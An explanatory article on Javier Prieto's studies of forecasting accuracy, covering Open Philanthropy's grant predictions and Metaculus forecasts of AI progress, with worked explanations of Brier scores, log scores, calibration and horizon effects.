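# Javier Prieto on forecasting track records and how far to trust AI timeline forecasts

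## Who is Javier Prieto, and how is a forecaster's accuracy measured?

Javier Prieto works on forecasting at Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder called Open Philanthropy until 2025. He has published two studies of track records, which are the scored results of a forecaster's past predictions. In *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, Prieto (2022) scored predictions that the funder's staff had made about their grants. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) scored a crowd's forecasts of progress in artificial intelligence.

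Prieto trained in physics and mathematics, interned at CERN and freelanced for two years before he joined Open Philanthropy in 2021. An Open Philanthropy staff page describes his job as supporting forecasting work led by Benjamin Tereick, an arrangement that began after both studies were published. Tereick arrived in August 2023, and Prieto later joined him full-time from Luke Muehlhauser's AI governance team, which had handled forecasting grants until then (Tereick 2024, *New Grantmaking Program*). By November 2025 Prieto was Senior Program Associate, Forecasting, according to the staff page *Javier Prieto* from Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy's new name). As of March 30, 2026, the funder no longer runs a separate Forecasting Fund and makes its key forecasting grants through other funds, such as the one for AI.

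### Why a funder keeps score

Coefficient Giving expected to direct around $1 billion in 2026 through its funds for AI and biosecurity. How best to spend the AI share depends partly on an AI timeline forecast, a prediction of when AI will reach a stated level of ability, such as matching people at most work. A ten-year research programme will finish too late if that point is five years away, but money spent in a hurry may do little good if it is forty years away. Coefficient Giving mentioned timelines to transformative AI in a 2026 hiring notice when explaining why it wanted more staff.

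The funder has to decide how much to believe such forecasts. Open Philanthropy complained that without scored forecasts there is little guidance on "whom to trust with such decisions and to what degree". Prieto reports that Muehlhauser also had a more everyday reason for using numbers. A colleague who writes that a grantee "seems likely" to reach a milestone might mean a 55% chance or a 90% chance, and a number shows which one is meant.

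Prieto's two studies bear on AI timelines only indirectly, because both score short-range questions and neither sets out a theory of when AI will reach any given level. About half of the grant predictions had a horizon (the time between making a forecast and learning the answer) of two years or less, and only 13% had a horizon of four years or more. The AI questions had horizons from six months to more than six years, but Prieto could score only those whose answers were known by June 2023.

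### Metaculus

The forecasts in the 2023 study come from Metaculus, an online platform that the physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin helped found in 2015. Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* explains that anyone can sign up and forecast, and that forecasters don't buy shares or stake money as they would on prediction markets such as Polymarket. Some Metaculus tournaments do pay prizes for accuracy, including the one Prieto studied.

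For yes-or-no questions on the platform, such as whether X will happen by date Y, users give the probability of a yes. For questions about a quantity or a date, they give a probability distribution over the possible answers. Once the answer is known, administrators resolve the question and forecasters receive their scores. If the facts stay unclear, or an assumption behind the question turns out to be false, nobody gets a score.

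Metaculus defines its community prediction as a median of users' forecasts that gives recent ones more weight. It also used to publish a separate Metaculus prediction, which it deprecated in November 2024. Peter Mühlbacher, Peter Scoblic and Will Aldred, writing for Metaculus, explain that this version weighted users by their past performance and then moved the result towards the extremes to compensate for systematic human biases. Prieto scored the Metaculus prediction as it stood when each question closed, so his results describe the accuracy of that combined forecast, not of a typical user.

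### Calibration and discrimination

It is hard to show that a single probability was wrong. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain and the day stays dry, the forecast may still have been sound, because such days should stay dry three times in ten. Only a large set of forecasts can show whether a forecaster's probabilities can be trusted, and it can be checked for two separate things.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. To check it, Prieto sorts predictions into bins ten percentage points wide and compares the average stated probability in each bin with the share that came true. Bins with more predictions give more precise estimates. Prieto starts by treating every true frequency from 0% to 100% as equally likely, then updates on the results to get a range that has a 90% probability of containing the true frequency. If seven of ten predictions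 come true, the range is roughly 44% to 86%. If 70 of 100 come true, it narrows to about 62% to 77%. A forecaster who had said 80% each time could still be well calibrated given the first result, but probably not given the second.

A forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing anything about which events are more likely than others. Prieto imagines a simplified market in which individual stocks rise and fall, the market as a whole stays flat and trading is free. Someone who gives every randomly chosen stock a 50% chance of rising over the next month will be perfectly calibrated but make no money. A trader who can pick out stocks with a 60% chance of rising, and is calibrated at that level, will make plenty, and one who can do the same at 80% will make more. The last two traders have discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that don't.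 Prieto calls this "resolution", which is easy to confuse with the resolution of a question.

### The Brier score

The Brier score captures both qualities in one number. For n yes-or-no questions, with p the stated probability of a yes and y equal to 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not,

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (p − y)²

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, so lower is better. A forecaster who is always certain and right scores 0, one who is always certain and wrong scores 1, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

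Suppose two forecasters answer the same ten yes-or-no questions, and five resolve yes. Forecaster A says 50% to all ten, so the gap between forecast and outcome is always 0.5, the squared gap is always 0.25, and A's score, the average squared gap, is 0.25. Forecaster B says 80% on five questions, four of which resolve yes, and 20% on the other five, one of which resolves yes. B leaned the right way on eight questions, each with a squared gap of 0.04, and the wrong way on two, each with a squared gap of 0.64. B's score is (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.16.

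A and B are both perfectly calibrated. Half of A's 50% forecasts came true, as did four fifths of B's 80% forecasts and one fifth of B's 20% forecasts. Only B is informative. To separate the two qualities, Prieto splits the score into three parts:

Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + base-rate variance

Miscalibration is the average squared difference between each stated probability and the share of events assigned that probability that came true. Discrimination is the average squared difference between those shares and the base rate b, the share of all events that came true. Base-rate variance is b × (1 − b), which depends only on the questions. Prieto calls it entropy, although it is the formula for a variance. With real data he estimates the shares from the bins, so the split is approximate when forecasts within a bin differ.

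A third forecaster, C, illustrates the effect of the first term. C sorts the ten questions as B does but says 100% where B says 80% and 0% where B says 20%.

| Forecaster | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Base-rate variance | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: always 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| B: 80% or 20% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| C: 100% or 0% | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

C discriminates as well as B, but overconfidence makes C's score 0.04 worse. A reader who had C's record could correct for this by reading each "100%" as 80%. A correction like this wouldn't help with A, whose forecasts don't differentiate between questions. Prieto presented the grant predictions at a June 2022 workshop on forecasting existential risks. His slides, *How accurate are Open Phil's predictions?* (2022), gave the funder's score as 0.217, with calibration nearly as good as A's and less than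 half of B's discrimination.

Brier scores from different sets of questions are hard to compare, partly because base rates differ. If only one event in ten happens, a forecaster who says 10% every time scores 0.09 without distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones, so 0.25 is far too easy a benchmark. Prieto could use 0.25 as his benchmark because about half of the grant predictions came true.

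A forecaster's score also depends on how hard the questions are. A forecaster who knows the exact chance of every event has an expected score of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 on events with a 90% chance, and 0.24 on events with a 60% chance. Metaculus defends its own record by pointing out that even a perfectly calibrated forecaster can score near 0.25 if the questions are close to coin flips. It is therefore impossible to tell from a middling score alone whether the forecaster was poor or the questions were hard.

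The Brier score also counts every question equally. In his slides, Prieto gives this as one reason good foresight does not amount to good decisions, because an event's probability has nothing to do with its importance. A forecaster can do well on a hundred staffing questions, miss the one outcome that mattered, and still have a good average score.

### The log score

Squaring the gap avoids rewarding exaggeration. A simpler rule would give forecasters a score equal to the probability they assigned to the actual outcome, but Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* uses a die to show that they could then score better by exaggerating. The chance of rolling a six is about 17%. Under the simpler rule, a forecast of 17% scores 0.72 on average, while a forecast of 5% scores 0.80. A scoring rule is "proper" if forecasters get their best average score by stating what they believe. The Brier score is proper, and so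 is the log score, which Prieto used in 2023 for questions about a quantity.

On such questions, the log score compares the probability density f(x) that the forecaster assigned to the true value x with the density u(x) it would have under a uniform distribution over the question's range.

Log score = log₂ ( f(x) / u(x) )

Higher is better. Prieto confirmed in a comment that with logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, and the score is the information that the forecast adds to the even spread. Suppose a question asks how many papers on some subject will appear in a given period, with a range of 0 to 1,000. An even spread puts 10% on each block of a hundred. If the forecaster put 20% on the block that holds the true value, evenly within the block, the density there is twice as high and the score is 1 bit. At 40% the score is 2 bits. At 10% it is zero, and at 5% it is −1. (The *Scores FAQ*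 uses natural logarithms, in which one bit is about 0.69.)

The log score penalizes confident errors much more heavily than the Brier score does. C twice gave probability zero to what then happened, but lost only 0.04 to miscalibration under the Brier score. The log score for yes-or-no questions would give C minus infinity. For questions about quantities, Metaculus prevents infinitely bad scores by adding a small uniform density to every forecast, so that no value inside the range has a density of zero.

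The even spread is a convenient baseline but not always a sensible one. If the writer of the papers question had set the range at 0 to 2,000, the even spread would have been half as dense, and the same forecast would have scored one bit more. For some quantities, Metaculus makes the spread even on a logarithmic scale instead, which also changes the baseline.

A low log score can mean either that the forecasters knew little or that the outcome was hard to predict. In the comments on the forum version of *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, a Metaculus employee gave the example of the sum of two dice. A perfect forecast gives 7 the highest probability and 2 and 12 the lowest. It beats the baseline of an even spread over the eleven possible sums only when the total is between 5 and 9, which happens two-thirds of the time. Its average score is about 0.19 bits, the highest possible.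 Prieto accepted the example and replied that forecasters should be compared with the best available baseline, which he had assumed was the even spread for the AI questions.

### Testing for bias

Neither score shows the direction of the errors, which matters a good deal for AI because a crowd that always expects progress to be slower than it is will mislead a funder differently from one that is merely vague. To test for direction, Prieto checks the true value's place in the forecast distribution, which is the probability that the forecast put on lower values. Suppose a forecast gives a 50% chance that the best system will score below 60 on some benchmark (a standard test of AI systems) and a 90% chance that it will score below 75. A score of 75 would then have a place of 0.9, and a score of 60 would have a place of 0.5.

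If forecasts are unbiased and calibrated, these places spread evenly from 0 to 1 over many questions, with a tenth of them below 0.1, half below 0.5, and so on. If they cluster near 1, the true values tend to be higher than forecast. Clustering at both ends means the distributions were too narrow, and clustering in the middle means they were too wide. Prieto reversed the scale for benchmarks where a lower score is better, so that a high place always meant faster progress than the crowd expected.

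He used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to judge whether a set of places departs from an even spread. The test finds the largest gap between the share of places below any given point and the share an even spread would put there, then calculates how often chance alone would produce a gap that large. With few questions, it detects only large biases, so passing is weak evidence that the forecasts were sound. Opposite errors can also cancel out when questions are pooled, as they did in 2023, when the crowd underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and publications. The test also doesn't reward discrimination, so a forecaster who answers every question with the usual spread of outcomes for that kind of question will pass, despite being only about as useful as A.

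## Why did Open Philanthropy's longer-range predictions look as accurate as its short-range ones?

Forecasts usually get worse as the horizon grows, but Prieto found no decline in Open Philanthropy's grant predictions. He suggests that staff chose their own questions and avoided the hardest ones when predicting far ahead. Evidence from other platforms fits this explanation, but he had no direct test of it. Gaps in his data also leave some doubt about whether accuracy stayed the same at longer horizons.

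### How staff made and scored predictions

An Open Philanthropy employee who investigates a grant recommends it in an internal write-up, which has an optional section for predictions. The template suggests looking through the write-up for "expectations or worries" to make predictions about. The investigator gives each prediction a probability and a date, and later marks it true, false or not assessed.

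One prediction gave a 70% chance that a grantee would have staff in at least two European countries besides the UK by January 1, 2018. Another gave a 20% chance that at least one human challenge trial (a study that deliberately infects volunteers) of a COVID-19 vaccine candidate would take place by July 1, 2022. Some predictions were harder to judge, such as a 75% chance that a trusted expert would think a grantee's work "very good" after two years.

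Once Open Philanthropy approves a grant, the predictions made for it go into a database. If the grant comes up for renewal, the investigator scores them while writing the renewal. Otherwise, the investigator is supposed to score them when they come due. By March 16, 2022, staff had made 2,850 predictions.

| Status | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Due, scored true | 382 |
| Due, scored false | 361 |
| Due, marked "not assessed" | 115 |
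| Due, not yet scored | 487 |
| Not yet due | 1,448 |
| No end date | 57 |

Of the 1,345 predictions that had come due, 743 had a true or false score. The other 602, about 45%, had no usable score.

### Good calibration, little discrimination

The 743 scored predictions had an average Brier score of 0.217, against the benchmark of 0.25. The median was 0.160, which is the score for giving 60% to something that then happens. In his slides, Prieto splits the average into miscalibration, discrimination and base-rate variance:

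0.004 − 0.037 + 0.250 = 0.217

Miscalibration of 0.004 means that the probabilities staff gave typically differed by about six percentage points from how often the predicted events happened. Discrimination was low, at 0.037 out of a possible 0.25, and the counts in Prieto's footnotes show why.

| Stated probability | True | False | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 5 | 39 | 11% |
| 10–20% | 10 | 32 | 24% |
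| 20–30% | 20 | 53 | 27% |
| 30–40% | 24 | 36 | 40% |
| 40–50% | 69 | 82 | 46% |
| 50–60% | 64 | 36 | 64% |
| 60–70% | 86 | 44 | 66% |
| 70–80% | 65 | 29 | 69% |
| 80–90% | 34 | 7 | 83% |
| 90–100% | 5 | 3 | 63% |

Just over half of the predictions, 381 of 743, fall in the three groups between 40% and 70%. (A prediction on a boundary belongs to the lower group, so 50% counts under 40–50%.) Staff were roughly right about how uncertain these events were, but they rarely identified events that were very likely or very unlikely.

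Luke Muehlhauser guessed that people can become calibrated just by reflecting on the limits of their knowledge, but that discrimination, or telling apart what will and won't happen, takes research. Staff made most of these forecasts in seconds or minutes, so if he is right, more time per forecast should improve the score. A commenter on Prieto's forum post suggested instead that investigators had picked the questions they felt most unsure about, which Prieto agreed was possible. In that case, the score partly reflects hard questions, and extra time might help much less.

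Comparisons with other forecasters don't settle this. Prieto cites a score of 0.21 for untrained first-year participants in the Good Judgment Project, which recruited volunteers to forecast world events, and 0.150 for the Metaculus community in May 2022. But the questions were very different, and forecasters in both places could update their answers as news came in, while grant investigators never revised theirs.

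### Were staff overconfident?

The group above 90% looks worst, with only five of eight predictions coming true. Prieto takes the 90% interval for a group with T true and F false predictions from a Beta(T + 1, F + 1) distribution. For this group that is Beta(6, 4), which weights each possible true frequency x in proportion to x⁵(1 − x)³. The middle 90% runs from 34.5% to 83.1%. For the 60–70% group, with 130 predictions, the same method gives about 59% to 73%.

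Even the wide interval doesn't reach 90%, which is some evidence that staff were overconfident when they felt nearly certain. That evidence is fragile, because if one more of the eight predictions had come true, the interval would have run from about 45% to 90%. The method also treats predictions as independent, but write-ups typically contained several, and one grant that went badly could have produced more than one of the three misses.

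Prieto concluded that the funder was reasonably well calibrated apart from this group and possibly the 70–80% group. Charles Dillon, who had also studied how accuracy varies with horizon, commented on Prieto's forum post that this was too generous. Events in the two lowest groups happened more often than staff predicted, and events in the three highest groups happened less often. Most of these gaps were within the margin of error, but Dillon argued that five small errors in the same direction were decent evidence of general overconfidence.

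Prieto called this a "very good point" and replied with three checks:

- He pooled the predictions into two groups, below and above 50%. Both groups were off in the direction that overconfidence would produce, but their 90% intervals still included perfect calibration. He considered this weak evidence.
- He calculated an overconfidence score that Metaculus used, and got 0.175. This means that the funder would have had its best Brier score if every forecast had been 17.5% closer to 50%, so that a 90% became an 83%. Prieto didn't know how to put an interval on this number.
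- He fitted a straight line to the ten points of the calibration curve. Perfect calibration gives a slope of 1, and overconfidence gives a lower one. The 95% interval for the slope was 0.772 to 0.996, which he considered stronger evidence than the other two checks.

The line fit gives the group of eight predictions as much weight as the group of 151. Another commenter, Dan Keys, recommended fitting the line to all 743 outcomes instead. The overconfidence score is already close to this, because it equals one minus the slope of a line fitted to every outcome and forced through the 50% point. The slope can also be used to estimate the score's missing interval, which would run from roughly 0.03 to 0.32 if the outcomes were independent. That range again suggests mild overconfidence.

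Dillon was probably right, then, but miscalibration adds only 0.004 to the Brier score. Even a perfect correction would improve the score from 0.217 to 0.213.

The pattern also doesn't show who was overconfident. Keys pointed out that a quarter of the staff could produce it alone, because overconfident people use extreme probabilities more often. Prieto had found large differences in calibration between individuals, and warned that his general advice to be less bold might not suit everyone. Another commenter suspected that some investigators went above 90% to persuade their colleagues to support a grant. Simple optimism explains the pattern less well, because it would make good outcomes rarer than staff predicted at every probability level, and the good outcomes they considered unlikely happened more often than they predicted. Prieto couldn't test for optimism directly because only 2% of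 the predictions were about bad outcomes.

Pooling predictions can hide differences in calibration between topics as well as between people. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, measured calibration on the prediction market Kalshi with a slope based on log-odds, so the values aren't comparable with Prieto's. In the last hour before closing, the slope was 1.34 for political contracts, whose prices were too close to 50%, and 0.69 for weather contracts, whose prices were too extreme. Open Philanthropy's predictions ranged from vaccine trials to cage-free pledges for hens, and a single calibration curve for all of them could average out such errors.

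### Self-scoring and missing scores

The investigator who wrote a prediction usually scored it too, because they were the funder's main contact with the grantee and often the only person who knew what had happened. Prieto warns that investigators may unknowingly pick events that are easy to predict or settle ambiguous cases in their own favour.

Prieto's slides mention Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being a good one once people aim for it. He was "personally very scared" of this, since investigators who choose and score their own predictions can easily game the result. An investigator who wanted a better Brier score could predict more near-certainties. The actual predictions don't look deliberately gamed, given how many are close to 50%, but lenient scoring wouldn't show up in the probabilities.

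The missing scores are a separate problem. Many of the 487 overdue predictions were about active grants, and staff don't score those predictions until they write the renewal. Grants up for renewal may well have gone better than others, so these predictions are unlikely to be a random sample. The 115 predictions marked "not assessed" include some that were too vague to judge, would have taken too long to check, or had conditions that were never met.

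The overdue predictions would need an average Brier score of about 0.30, a good deal worse than always predicting 50%, to bring the funder's overall average to chance level. That seems unlikely. A smaller shift is quite possible, however, and it could distort the comparison between short-range and long-range predictions if the long-range ones were more likely to go unscored.

### Why accuracy might not fall with horizon

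Prieto found no clear relationship between a prediction's accuracy and how far ahead it reached. Three quarters of the predictions reached less than three years ahead, and only 13% reached four years or more. He slightly underestimates these time spans because he measures them from when the investigator submitted the write-up, sometimes long after making the prediction.

The small number of long-range predictions is a bigger limitation. If 13% of the scored predictions had horizons of at least four years, there would be about 97. The true number is probably lower, since any such prediction had to be made by March 2018 to come due in time. Individual Brier scores vary so much that the average of 97 would have a 95% margin of error of about 0.04, which is larger than Open Philanthropy's entire advantage over chance (0.033). The long-range predictions could therefore have been noticeably less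 accurate than the rest without Prieto being able to tell.

If the flat result is real, question selection could explain it. Investigators may avoid long-range questions that look hopelessly uncertain, but answer difficult short-range ones because most of the relevant information is already available. Suppose hiring questions have an expected Brier score of 0.16 at one year and 0.20 at four, while policy questions score 0.24 at one year and 0.25 at four. An investigator who asks equal numbers of both at one year, but only hiring questions at four, will average 0.20 both times, even though both kinds of question are harder at four years.

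Prieto also suggests that long-range predictions may more often concern well-defined processes, where the difficulty of predicting depends more on the number and complexity of the steps than on how long they take. For example, a prediction about what a research project will find can't be scored until the research is done, but a year's delay doesn't make the finding any harder to predict.

He supports the selection theory by comparing three forecasting projects.

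| Project | Who chose the questions | Accuracy at longer horizons |
|---|---|---|
| Good Judgment Project | Outside parties | Worse |
| Metaculus | Mostly community members, for everyone to answer | Worse, but less clearly |
| PredictionBook | The forecasters themselves | Better |

PredictionBook is a website where people record and score their own predictions, so it is the closest of the three to Open Philanthropy's system. The order matches what Prieto's theory predicts, but there are only three projects, and they differ in other ways. niplav notes in *Range and Forecasting Accuracy* that PredictionBook doesn't require strict criteria for settling a question and lets anyone judge the outcome. Lenient scoring could explain some of its good long-range results.

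Better evidence comes from comparing forecasts on the same question. niplav analysed about 48,000 forecasts from Metaculus and 44,000 from PredictionBook. Across all questions, horizon had almost no correlation with the Brier score (0.02 on Metaculus and −0.02 on PredictionBook). But on both sites, forecasts on the same question were generally more accurate when made closer to the resolution date. A longer horizon does make a question harder to forecast, but differences between questions can hide the effect. The grant predictions can't be compared this way because each has only one forecast.

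Prieto formed all his hypotheses after looking at the data, and described the analysis as "narrative speculations" rather than "scientific hypothesis testing".

### How to test the explanation

The most direct test of Prieto's explanation would be to have someone other than the investigator choose the questions. If he is right, accuracy should then fall as the horizon grows. A forum commenter proposed this as a way to get more relevant predictions, with one employee writing up the grant and a colleague reading it and asking for forecasts. Prieto replied that Open Philanthropy was already trying something similar, but that it would be difficult to expand because a colleague needs a lot of background to ask good questions, investigators have little time to provide it, and most of it is confidential.

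Asking the same question for several dates would also help. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) does this with questions generated automatically from public data, such as whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by a given amount. Forecasters answer each question for eight dates, from seven days to ten years ahead, so the distant dates don't get an easier set of questions. A later date can still make some questions easier, though. For example, a stock index is more likely to be higher in ten years than in a week. The outcomes of the first ten-year forecasts won't be known until 2034.

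Prieto proposed looking at Hypermind, a prediction market where outside parties commission the questions. *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi* (Servan-Schreiber, 2026) analyses 1,141 resolved markets from 2014 to 2026. It doesn't break down accuracy by horizon, but it links to the full trading history, which is now public. Most of these markets ran for months or years, so the trading history should show whether accuracy falls over horizons of that length when forecasters can't choose the questions.

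## How well did Metaculus forecast AI progress, and how firm is the evidence?

In the tournament Prieto studied, Metaculus users did somewhat better than chance. They underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of AI papers. The evidence is weaker than the total of 69 scored questions suggests, because many of them were about the same quantity at different dates, and a few extreme scores changed the averages a lot.

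### The tournament

Open Philanthropy commissioned the forecasts in 2019, and the tournament opened in December 2020. Metaculus offered $43,500 to the best forecasters in three rounds of about 30 questions each, which asked about the state of AI 6, 12 and 24 months after the round opened. To qualify, contestants also had to answer longer-range questions that would resolve too late to count towards the prizes. Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020) explains that the organisers wanted to see how accuracy changes with horizon.

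This avoids one problem with Open Philanthropy's grant predictions, which is that grant investigators chose their own questions. Here, the organisers chose the questions, and anyone who wanted a prize had to answer all of them.

Of the 111 questions, 69 had a clear answer by June 2023. On those 69, forecasting closed between four months and two years before the answer came. They fall into four categories:

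- **Benchmarks:** for example, the best score at finding objects in the COCO collection of photographs.
- **Computing power:** for example, the combined speed of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers.
- **Paper counts:** for example, the number of new preprints on reinforcement learning.
- **Economic indicators:** for example, the market value of Google's parent company, Alphabet.

### Which way did the crowd err?

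Prieto tests for bias by looking at where each outcome fell in the crowd's forecast distribution, on a scale from 0 to 1. A value near 1 means progress was faster than the crowd expected, and unbiased forecasts average about 0.5. Prieto doesn't report averages by category, but they can be calculated from his question-by-question data.

| Category | Questions | Average place | Average log score (bits) |
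|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 32 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| Computing power | 10 | 0.24 | −0.60 |
| Paper counts | 17 | 0.23 | 1.00 |
| Economic indicators | 10 | 0.37 | 1.21 |
| All | 69 | 0.44 | 0.70 |

Prieto found no evidence of bias across all the questions combined, because the errors in different categories largely cancelled out. When the categories are considered separately, benchmarks improved faster than forecast, while computing power and the number of papers grew more slowly. The economic forecasts were also a little too high, but chance could explain the error. The 95% interval for benchmarks doesn't overlap with those for computing power or papers, and it overlaps with the one for economics by only two percentage points.

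On several benchmarks, Metaculus forecasters seem to have expected the current record to stand. In early 2021 they put half of their probability for the COCO record in June between 57.3 and 57.6, almost exactly at the existing record. A new paper beat that record about a month after forecasting closed, and the question resolved at 58.7. Prieto did not find the jump surprising given the trend over previous years. Forecasters made the opposite mistake with the number of papers, expecting exponential growth to continue. They predicted about 9,600 preprints on natural language processing in the year to January 2022, and there were 8,066.

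The 32 benchmark questions cover only 13 benchmarks, most of them at two or three dates. One record on SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, settled all three questions about it. Prieto treats such answers as independent, which makes the intervals too narrow. A calculation that is not Prieto's, averaging within each benchmark and then across the 13, gives an average place of 0.62 with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.79. The interval includes 0.5, so on this calculation the bias could be due to chance.

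The result depends heavily on one Atari game, Montezuma's Revenge. The record for that game equalled the lowest answer the question allowed, so its place in the crowd's forecast was automatically 0, even though the crowd had put a lot of probability very close to it. Without that game, the interval runs from 0.53 to 0.81. The crowd probably did underestimate progress on these benchmarks, but the evidence is weaker than a count of 32 suggests.

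Prieto says the results fit a picture in which AI improves surprisingly fast on well-defined tests while attention and real-world impact lag, but he gives reasons to doubt it. The supercomputer rankings mostly cover machines that run numerical simulations, and some of the fastest have no graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work. Paper counts over six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on underlying growth. Most of the questions also came due before or very soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and Prieto felt that the period since then was qualitatively different.

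### How much better than chance?

The tournament forecasts had an average log score of 0.701, compared with 2.17 for all resolved questions about quantities on the site. This means the crowd typically gave the true value about 1.6 times the probability density of an even spread in the tournament, and about 4.5 times across the site. About 70% of the tournament forecasts beat the even spread. Prieto described this as narrowly beating chance, and suggested that the questions were harder than usual or that people forecast less carefully, despite the prizes.

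If the questions were independent, the 95% interval for the average would run from about 0.2 to 1.2 bits, so the crowd very likely had some skill. But six questions disproportionately affect the average.

The crowd scored 24 bits, half of its total, on just four benchmark questions. Two were about Montezuma's Revenge, one was about predicting text and one was about turning questions into database queries. In each case the crowd had concentrated its probability in a narrow range at or beside the right answer. Without these four, its average for benchmarks falls from 0.79 bits to 0.04, which is no better than spreading probability evenly. The crowd's apparent skill at forecasting benchmarks therefore comes almost entirely from these few narrow forecasts.

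The crowd lost nearly 14 bits on the other two questions, which asked how much performance a dollar would buy on the best-value graphics card. For January 2022 it expected about 69 points per dollar on a standard test, and the actual figure was 23. Prieto blamed a price spike caused by pandemic supply problems and demand from cryptocurrency miners, both of which were temporary. Leaving out all six questions gives an average of 0.60, which is close to the original figure only because the large gains and losses partly offset each other.

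Prieto's data also show that when the crowd was too optimistic, the truth fell below the 10th percentile of its forecast 14 times and between the 10th and the 50th 24 times. He wrote that the lower range was the more likely one, which is true only after adjusting for the upper range, which covers four times as much probability. Fourteen is twice as many as a calibrated forecaster would expect, which suggests that the crowd didn't take the possibility of very slow progress seriously enough.

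### Metaculus's objections

Peter Mühlbacher, a research scientist at Metaculus, raised several objections in the comments on Prieto's post. In one, he used the example of the two dice to show that beating an even spread only 70% of the time isn't necessarily a poor result.

He also thought it unfair to compare 0.701 with 2.17. Many of the AI questions closed more than a year before they resolved, which is unusual on Metaculus. On a typical question, forecasters can keep updating until the answer is nearly known, so the final forecast gets a high score. Prieto hadn't checked the usual gap between closing and resolution for the whole site, but agreed that the caveat was important if that gap was much less than a year. The average gap in the tournament data is 390 days. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about whether AI is harder to forecast than other subjects.

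Metaculus had already defended its record in a 2023 review of 152 AI questions, after another analysis found a Brier score of 0.237 on a subset of the questions and called Metaculus's yes-or-no forecasts "near chance". Metaculus scored all of the questions, averaging over the time each one was open.

| Forecast | Brier score (64 yes-or-no questions) | CRPS (88 questions about quantities) |
|---|---|---|
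| Community prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Baseline (50% or an even spread) | 0.250 | 0.172 |

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) turns a forecast of a quantity into a series of yes-or-no forecasts, such as whether the value will be below 10, below 11 and so on, and averages their Brier scores. Lower scores are better. Unlike the log score, CRPS gives credit for coming close. The crowd's COCO forecast was only about a point too low, but it lost 2.6 bits on the log score because it put almost no probability on the actual result, 58.7. Under CRPS, the crowd's lead over an even spread of probability was far too large to be explained by luck.

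Prieto scored the Metaculus prediction, which adjusts the crowd's forecast towards the extremes. In a discussion of the review, Metaculus staff said that the community prediction, a plain median, had a better log score on AI questions about quantities, because the crowd was already overconfident on its worst questions and the adjustment made this worse. Prieto's figure may therefore understate how well the median would have done.

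The review is good evidence that Metaculus beats naive baselines on AI questions as a group. It's weaker evidence about any one kind of question, since it mixes technical milestones with export bans, company strategy and funding. Metaculus warns that a good record across all of them doesn't guarantee accuracy on a specific one.

### Did experts do better?

In late 2019 and early 2020, Metaculus ran a separate series of AI questions for a mix of its top forecasters and AI safety experts. By the time of Prieto's study, 34 had resolved. On the 11 about quantities, the group's average log score was 1.766, compared with 0.701 for the later tournament. A score of 1.766 means the forecasts gave the correct answer about 3.4 times the probability density that an even spread would have given it. Prieto found no evidence of bias in this group. On the 23 yes-or-no questions, he found very weak evidence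 of underconfidence, meaning that the probabilities may have been too close to 50%.

These scores aren't good evidence that experts are better at forecasting AI, because the two groups answered different questions and their log scores aren't directly comparable. The average also comes from only 11 questions. If scores varied as much in the earlier series as in the tournament, the gap of about 1.1 bits has a 95% margin of error of roughly 1.4 bits. And since the expert group also included Metaculus's best forecasters, even a reliable difference wouldn't show whether the experts or those forecasters were responsible. A fair test would give both groups the same questions at the same time.

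### Accuracy and horizon

Prieto found no sign that accuracy fell as the horizon grew. The average score was 0.69 bits for the 46 questions that closed up to about a year before resolution and 0.73 bits for the 23 that closed about two years before.

This seems to count against Prieto's explanation for the same pattern in the grant predictions. If accuracy held up there because staff avoided the hardest long-range questions, it should have fallen in the tournament, where contestants couldn't avoid any questions. But the tournament data are too noisy to settle the matter.

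Prieto fitted a straight line to log score against horizon and got a 95% interval for the slope of −0.002 to 0.002. This looks like a precise zero, but his data record horizons in days, and refitting the line to them gives the same interval. Multiplied by 365, the lower end is a loss of about 0.7 bits per year:

−0.002 × 365 = −0.73

Without the rounding, the interval runs from a loss of 0.9 bits per year to a gain of 0.8. Prieto doesn't give these yearly figures, but they follow from his. Since the crowd's average lead over an even spread was 0.7 bits, his result is equally compatible with one extra year erasing that lead and with accuracy improving.

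The two graphics card questions also affect this comparison, because both had horizons of less than a year. Without them, the shorter-range average rises to 1.03 bits, while the longer-range average stays at 0.73. Dropping awkward questions after seeing the answers isn't a fair test, and the difference would still be within the margin of error. But a temporary price spike could have hidden a real decline in accuracy at longer range.

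The original set included questions with horizons of more than six years, but none of the scored forecasts was made much more than two years before its question resolved.

### Did the benchmark bias last?

Mühlbacher asked whether the bias was likely to persist or might be a statistical artefact. Prieto replied that he was about 80% confident that Metaculus had underestimated benchmark progress so far. He didn't assume this would continue, because forecasters might have learned to expect more or AI progress might slow down. He wouldn't bet on a slowdown, but he thought forecasters had probably adjusted already, adding that "it has certainly happened to me".

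Mühlbacher then opened a Metaculus question about where the answers to unresolved benchmark questions would fall on average, and noted that forecasters might now overreact to Prieto's findings. Charles Dillon's earlier analysis, *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* (2021), also gave reason for caution about inferring a lasting bias, because it had found weak signs that the community expected more progress than occurred.

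Later results from the tournament are mixed at best. Metaculus asked forecasters to predict the best score in December 2024 on the miniImageNet benchmark for recognising a type of object from a single example. The community expected 88.1%, but the best score was 86.11%, the same as in February 2023.

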